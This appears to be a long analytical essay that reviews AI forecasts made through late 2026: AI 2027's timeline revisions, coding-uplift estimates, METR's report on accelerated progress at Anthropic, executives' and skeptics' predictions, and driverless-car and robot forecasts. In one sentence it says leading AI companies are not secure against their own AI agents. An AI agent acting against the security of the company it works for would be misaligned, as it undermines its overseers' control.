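Lifland defends his curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. He also thinks that an AI able to do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, but many to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. The first argument doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite, which could be 2027 or 2053, and Lifland chose the curve's shape partly by intuition. The evidence so far is against the second, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises more steeply with length once tasks exceed 30 minutes.

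The team corrected parts of the model in July 2025, and Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He was also reacting to a METR experiment in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, replaced the model with one that relates AI's abilities to effective compute instead of to the calendar. Modeled progress therefore slows when companies expand computing power and staff more slowly, and speeds up when AI does more of the research. Lifland now gives 90% weight to horizons growing faster than exponentially, twice as much as before titotal's critique, so the new model did not settle that dispute.

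These are the years by which the two forecasters thought each milestone as likely as not, from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the group's later updates:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
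| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that AI 2027 had moved its forecast for the end of the world to a later date. The Independent put the delay at about three years. The authors complained that journalists had compared their old most likely year with a new median, and had presented output from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Both complaints were fair, but the reported delay was about right. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

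Three months later the medians moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to AI agents becoming better at coding than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This second change was a judgment about how much ability is enough, which no measurement could have settled. It removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months.

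### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the group preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, because this didn't require guessing which horizon was enough. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That is log₂ 19, or 4.25 doublings, which takes about 21 months. The calculation is easy to repeat with other values:

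| Assumption changed | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 4.25 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| AC at an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift that counts as an Automated Coder matters least here, but the present uplift matters a good deal, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company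 as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings, and considers that very unlikely. In May, METR had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and wording, among other things.

The five-month doubling time relies partly on the same surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. These two figures are a poor basis for a growth rate, because the first was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from another survey. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had been unusually far above the trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

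Kokotajlo points out that if employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the growth rate is still right. The estimate of the present level would still be too high, however. If uplift minus 1 were a third of his estimate, reaching 19 would take an extra 1.6 doublings, or eight months.

The group combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. I give that agreement less weight because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits it may have leaned toward its existing views without noticing.

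### How the scenario has held up

In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. "AI 2027" titled its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation", which described those months well. It also put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the measured gap was about seven months.

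AI 2027's clearest misses were about people and governments. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, but the authors have seen no sign of this. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then. The authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI is, particularly because neither is secure against its own AI agents. The largest numerical error was about how important the public would consider AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase.

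The percentage also depends on which predictions it includes. The group dropped older ones from the August comparison, including some about mid-2025 benchmarks. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that in the earlier grading, measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data center construction had raised the average. Someone from the project replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that was far behind what it had predicted.

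### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's November report on Anthropic changed that assessment. METR had access to the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could easily be 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence is an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

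METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used that figure.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence. The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier. These figures are also weak evidence, because they come from quick polls on the company's chat system.

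Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer now contributed eight times as much code per day as before 2025, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that in several standard economic models, eight times as much code implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

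The philosopher Toby Ord read the index differently. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for that, he estimated that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had made a similar point about Mythos Preview and added that Anthropic may tune its models more to its own benchmarks than to outside ones. If Ord is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.4, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and most of the surprise disappears. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

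Buck Shlegeris, another researcher on AI risk, replied that the index was the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, says it made the twofold estimate more believable, but also that much of it allowed several interpretations and that METR's own staff disagreed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

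METR's summary lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes missed gains in real usefulness. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident.

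### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, a month before METR's report, Google DeepMind said that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

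People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind. That doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because METR found the acceleration at Anthropic also came mainly from AI assisting people. The steady index is better evidence against a large speed-up. The index may be steady because the feedback loop is weak, as Naam argues, or because Google had less useful tools. *My picture of the present in AI* had guessed that Google's speed-up was much smaller than its rivals' because its models were worse at coding and its staff used them less well. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more to the tests.

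In an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He gave no numbers, so the remark doesn't overturn the October finding. He may have meant something broader than the October analysis measured, or the situation may have changed within weeks.

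### The forecast of November 2026

On November 10, five days after METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They estimated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later, although in August events had still been behind the scenario overall.

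They reached dates for SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of autonomy | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on Epoch AI's ability index | July or December 2027 |
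| Use Davidson's simple model of a feedback loop in software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the December 2025 model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the straight-line methods leave out further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. But the six forecasts are not independent, because several use Anthropic's internal figures. Davidson's model gives its date only if software can keep improving itself without more chips.

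The earliest date comes from the least reliable method. Under the model, METR's speed-up had a less than 4% chance of happening. The forecasters kept only the few simulated histories that contained such a speed-up and looked at what happened next. This works if the model is sound and the world is on one of its unlikely paths, but if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those histories may be no guide to 2027. Adding an estimate that AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May already made the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

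Others also changed their minds. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and now leans more toward superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

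## Dates given by company heads and their critics

Until METR's report on Anthropic, most surveys and panels put human-level AI in the 2040s or later. The heads of AI companies were already naming 2026 and 2027, usually in interviews and seldom with a probability. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk founded xAI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and grades such statements, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quote many of theirs:

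| Who and when | What would happen | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Mostly missed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet |
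| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Late |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone | 2026 to 2030 | No sign of it |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Not yet |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI, which he calls a sloppy term | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

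### Amodei on code and jobs

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) took the 90% figure to mean all code produced anywhere, and its photo caption replaced "may" with "will".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months later, reads the prediction charitably, as covering only Anthropic's own code, and estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines that staff merged into the company's software. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held for many teams but not all. By January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70–90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*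 (Nolan, 2026). The share was far lower elsewhere, with AI writing about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Even if AI wrote 90% of code, that would mean less than it seems to. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of that work, the engineer saves 27% of the working day and gets about 1.4 times as much done. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

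At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027, a month from now. At Google DeepMind, people were still involved in most code changes in October 2026.

Amodei's forecast about jobs is harder to grade. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* contrasts this with a July 2026 analysis by Anthropic's own chief economist, Peter McCrory. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and workers in the occupations that use Claude most to automate tasks had fared no worse than others. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But Anthropic now hires a much smaller share of junior technical staff, according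 to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The five years end in 2030, and even then low unemployment wouldn't strictly prove Amodei wrong, because he said only that this could happen.

### Altman and OpenAI's targets

Altman also hedged, writing that in 2025 "we may see" the first agents join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as a miss. Programmers did start handing work to agents that year, but few companies outside the software industry could show a material change.

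OpenAI's forecasts have also been too cautious. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028, but its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that, by its own assessment, it had met the first target. In October its agents finished nearly half of its shorter research tasks without help, which fits the word "intern" fairly well. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so OpenAI's second target is no longer earlier than outside forecasts.

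### Dates that move and a date that doesn't

In July 2020 Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. By 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human in 2025, and in 2025 he said that superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". Yet he gave xAI's Grok 5 model only about a 10% chance of achieving AGI, according to jdinkla's list of predictions. His dates for self-driving cars slipped in much the same way as those for AI.

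Critics accuse Amodei of the same thing, because he said "two or three years" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023 and again in 2025, but the two statements were about different levels of AI. In 2023 he meant an AI that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and AI met that description in text roughly on time. In 2025 Anthropic expected that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface, work alone for days or weeks, and be able to control physical equipment. AI has reached that level in mathematics but not in most disciplines.

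In 2025, Hassabis estimated that AI that could invent something like general relativity was three to five years away, and AGI five to ten. By early 2026 he said "maybe within five years", and in October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that he expected AGI within two to three. His standard for AGI is high. He has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

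Legg has expected human-level AI around 2028 since about 2009, before DeepMind existed. In 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be a simple "proto-AGI" that had learned to see, hear, move and use language. DeepMind's Gato, which could do most of this but not hear, came in 2022, more than two years late. On November 25, 2026, Digg reported, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He means an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, not one that can match Einstein. Unlike most of the others, he has given a probability that can be scored. The 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and 0.42 if it doesn't.

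### What the skeptics said AI would not do

Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of that year, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as correct. He had drawn up the tasks with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said AI would probably match world-class mathematicians within a year. Marcus called that "pure fantasy", but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem fourteen months later.

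Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* in November 2025 that AGI would not come in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and probably not this decade. None of those dates has passed. He noted in support that even Daniel Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would come this decade, but Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in early 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. In March 2025 he told the *Big Technology* podcast that there was "absolutely no way" AI would amount to a country of geniuses in a data center within two years, and that language models could not invent solutions to new problems. The two-year prediction has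 three months left and may well hold. The claim about new problems now looks wrong, though LeCun could reply that models trained with reinforcement learning to search for proofs are no longer just language models. He expects human-level AI in about a decade.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 of "over-prediction going on in the industry", as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) recounts. He thought it would take about a decade before people could hire an AI agent like an employee or an intern. Three months later he wrote on X that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December, though he still found subtle conceptual errors in their work. His forecast runs to about 2035, but he seems to have underestimated how soon agents would be useful in his own work.

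Marcus and LeCun have therefore been most accurate when they claimed broadly that AI would not soon replace people, and least accurate when they named a particular thing it couldn't do.

### Were the company heads only slightly early?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He wrote that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

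Some narrow technical predictions with short deadlines have come true, though sometimes late. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code took at least ten months to come true at Anthropic, rather than three to six, and Schmidt's prediction about AI in mathematics took fourteen months rather than a year. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work alone for eight hours by mid-2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark on METR's tasks early that year.

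Todd's rule works less well for claims about AI in general. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, expected agents that could act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026, but the longest horizon METR has measured is 27 hours. Musk's record doesn't fit "only a little" either. The rule allows a forecast to take up to three times as long as promised, so Musk's 2020 forecast of less than five years couldn't be called wrong until 2035. In 18 months, Todd could test only forecasts with short deadlines.

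*2025 in AI predictions* found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, while Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it. Todd looked mainly at panels and surveys, where participants answer whatever the organizers ask. *2025 in AI predictions* collected statements that attracted attention, and people who expect little to happen next year rarely make headlines. The two also covered different questions. Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, while forecasts of AI replacing workers have mostly been too high. Todd's "almost everyone" is also too strong, since Epoch AI found that AI Digest's readers came close on most benchmarks for 2025.

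AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. Such a count puts optimists at a disadvantage, because a wrong prediction of "by next year" can be counted after a year, while a correct prediction of "not for a decade" can't be counted for ten.

### Money, self-selection and inside knowledge

Marcus argues that talk of imminent AGI helps OpenAI and Anthropic raise enormous sums. Consistent with that, Hassabis, whose company can draw on Google's profits, gave later dates in 2025 than Amodei and Altman. Redwood Research complains more narrowly that Amodei had an incentive to say his forecast about code had come true and didn't clearly correct the record. But financial interest doesn't predict everyone's views. Marc Benioff called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", though his company, Salesforce, sells AI agents. Skeptics can have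 a stake too, since LeCun has left Meta and founded a company built on a rival approach to AI.

Company heads may predict early dates more because optimists about AI choose to start AI companies than because they want to promote those companies. Legg held his view before he had a company to promote. But sincerity isn't evidence that they are right, because optimists would fill these companies whatever the facts were.

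People at AI companies also know things that outsiders don't. The survey by Sacher and colleagues gives some idea of how much this could explain the difference in forecasts. In August 2026 they compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 Anthropic staff. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Similarly, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, although the public's share rose to 44% in a second poll in September.

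TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the gap, staff would also rate today's AI more highly. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because someone who has seen several unreleased models may have learned how quickly models improve without rating the latest one much more highly.

Experience and occupation explain part of the difference. These are the average shares of their own work that people expected AI to be able to do by 2030:

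| Group | Share of own work |
|---|---|
| US workers | 28% |
| US workers in computing, engineering and science | 33% |
| Those among them who use AI regularly | 40% |
| Anthropic staff | 75% |

Comparing Anthropic staff with technical workers who use AI regularly narrows the 47-point gap to 35 points. The rest must come from something else about working there, such as inside knowledge, larger AI budgets, self-selection or the views of colleagues, which the survey can't separate.

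Most Anthropic staff thought US unemployment would exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers about AI's abilities, adoption and time savings into an economic model. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%, compared with actual growth of 2.2% last year. Respondents did not have to say whether they believed those growth rates. Although staff expected AI to take over most of their work, 95% thought Anthropic would employ more people a year from now.

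### Forecasters who move together

If well-informed people reached similar dates separately, their agreement would be good evidence for those dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters, including Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and the Metaculus community. It uses one definition of the milestone, which is that machines can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though some of the forecasts fit it only loosely.

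Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus, and only Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. If eight people each revised their dates in a random direction, the chance of all eight moving the same way would be under 1%.

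The forecasters all saw the same new models, so their forecasts could reasonably move together. But they also read one another, and some work together. FutureSearch, for example, helped produce the timeline forecast for AI 2027. Their errors are therefore likely to be related, which makes their average less reliable than that of 15 independent forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, their average is as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. Nobody has measured *ρ* for this group, but if it were 0.5, the average of all 15 would be about as informative as that of two independent forecasters.

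## Driverless cars and humanoid robots

Company heads were naming dates for driverless cars years before they named dates for AGI, so most of those promises have already come due. These are some of the best known:

| Who and when | What would happen | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | 2020, in some suburbs of Phoenix |
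| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Nissan sells several self-driving models | 2020 | Not yet |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | Urmson's son, then 11, won't need a driver's license at 16 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels, in large numbers | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
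| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Began in 2022, ended in 2023 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million driverless Tesla taxis | 2020 | Missed |

Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, grew out of Google's driverless car project. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo now hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five years later than it first expected.

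The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has graded forecasts about robots every year since 2018. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and he counts none as fulfilled. His standard is strict, since he doesn't call a car driverless if people help it remotely.

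### The service in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers in 15 US cities with nobody in the driver's seat and sells over 500,000 rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Its weekly rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, Oh reported for Sherwood News, which works out to doubling about every six and a half months.

Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The figure in November was still "over 500,000", though the company may be selling more rides than it has announced. With 4,000 cars, 500,000 rides a week is about 18 per car per day. A million would take about 36 per car per day, or twice as many cars. Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, gives a target of 8,000 cars by the end of this year. In October, Waymo had ten weeks to double a fleet that had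 grown by about a third in the previous ten months, so it will probably miss both targets.

About two thirds of the cars are in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to a Bloomberg estimate reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Houston had about 50.

Tesla is far behind Waymo. Its Robotaxi service covers small parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slow streets, and had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Waymo's cars drive about that far in four days. In July 2025 Musk promised that private owners could let their Teslas drive unsupervised in some areas by the end of that year. Tesla now plans to allow this in the second quarter of 2027, but only for cars that join its taxi network and only in the districts the network already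 serves, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*.

Waymo's safety record is good. Waymo (2026) compared 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same five metropolitan areas. It found 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. This is the company's own analysis, and the result depends on its estimate of how often people crash. Even if that estimate were double the true rate, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

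The number of crashes is rising because the fleet is growing. It tripled in Los Angeles County last year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). But crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023, and about 80% of this year's crashes in the county caused no apparent injury.

### Why it took so long

Waymo equates its 270 million miles with 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles each. A typical driver would therefore meet an event that happens once in a million miles about once in a lifetime. Waymo's cars drove about 3.8 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so they met such an event roughly every two days.

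People handle most of these events by understanding what is going on. In November 2025 Brooks was waiting for a delivery on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. A FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks stood in front of it until it backed away, and it tried twice more. A human driver would have seen that the truck wasn't going to move soon and turned around. In the 1970s Michie gave much the same reason why walking to the tobacconist would be hard for a machine.

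Proving that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. Traffic accidents in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has the same death rate, *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. With *r* at 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016 and noted that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

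Waymo's cars have now driven farther than that, but this simple test no longer applies to them, because people have died in crashes that involved them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo could show a difference in injury crashes much sooner, though it still needed tens of millions of miles. The practical way to drive that many is to run a taxi service, and the public has to accept the service before that evidence exists. One bad accident can end such a service. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, the General Motors company, dragged a woman along the street after another car had hit her. Cruise was not open about what had happened, and General Motors stopped the service within weeks and closed it permanently in December 2024.

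The cars also rely on human help. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups who provide it at Waymo. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers go out to close doors left open. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis make money, but the companies don't publish it.

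Suppose each car needs help four times an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. One helper can then handle 30 cars, and 1,000 cars need 34 helpers. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 requests an hour per car, one helper can handle only four cars, and the company needs 250 helpers. Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service.

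A robotaxi company can copy its software to a new city in seconds, but it also has to map the streets, build depots and chargers, hire cleaners and get permission. Waymo can go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, but it takes much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis. Waymo expects its first riders in Toronto in 2028. Until this year it avoided cities with much snow. It also stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. Lyft maintains Waymo's cars in Nashville and would benefit from their success, but its finance chief told Sriram, in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*, that robotaxis would take "a long time" to spread. He blamed the hardware, the rules, and public anger at AI over data centers and lost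 jobs.

### Brooks's record as a skeptic

On January 1, 2018, before most of the car promises had come due, Brooks published dozens of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a certain year. He promised to grade the predictions every year until January 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Situation in late 2026 |
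|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere, in at least part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | In San Francisco since 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | At most 15 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models |
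| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that carries a package from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
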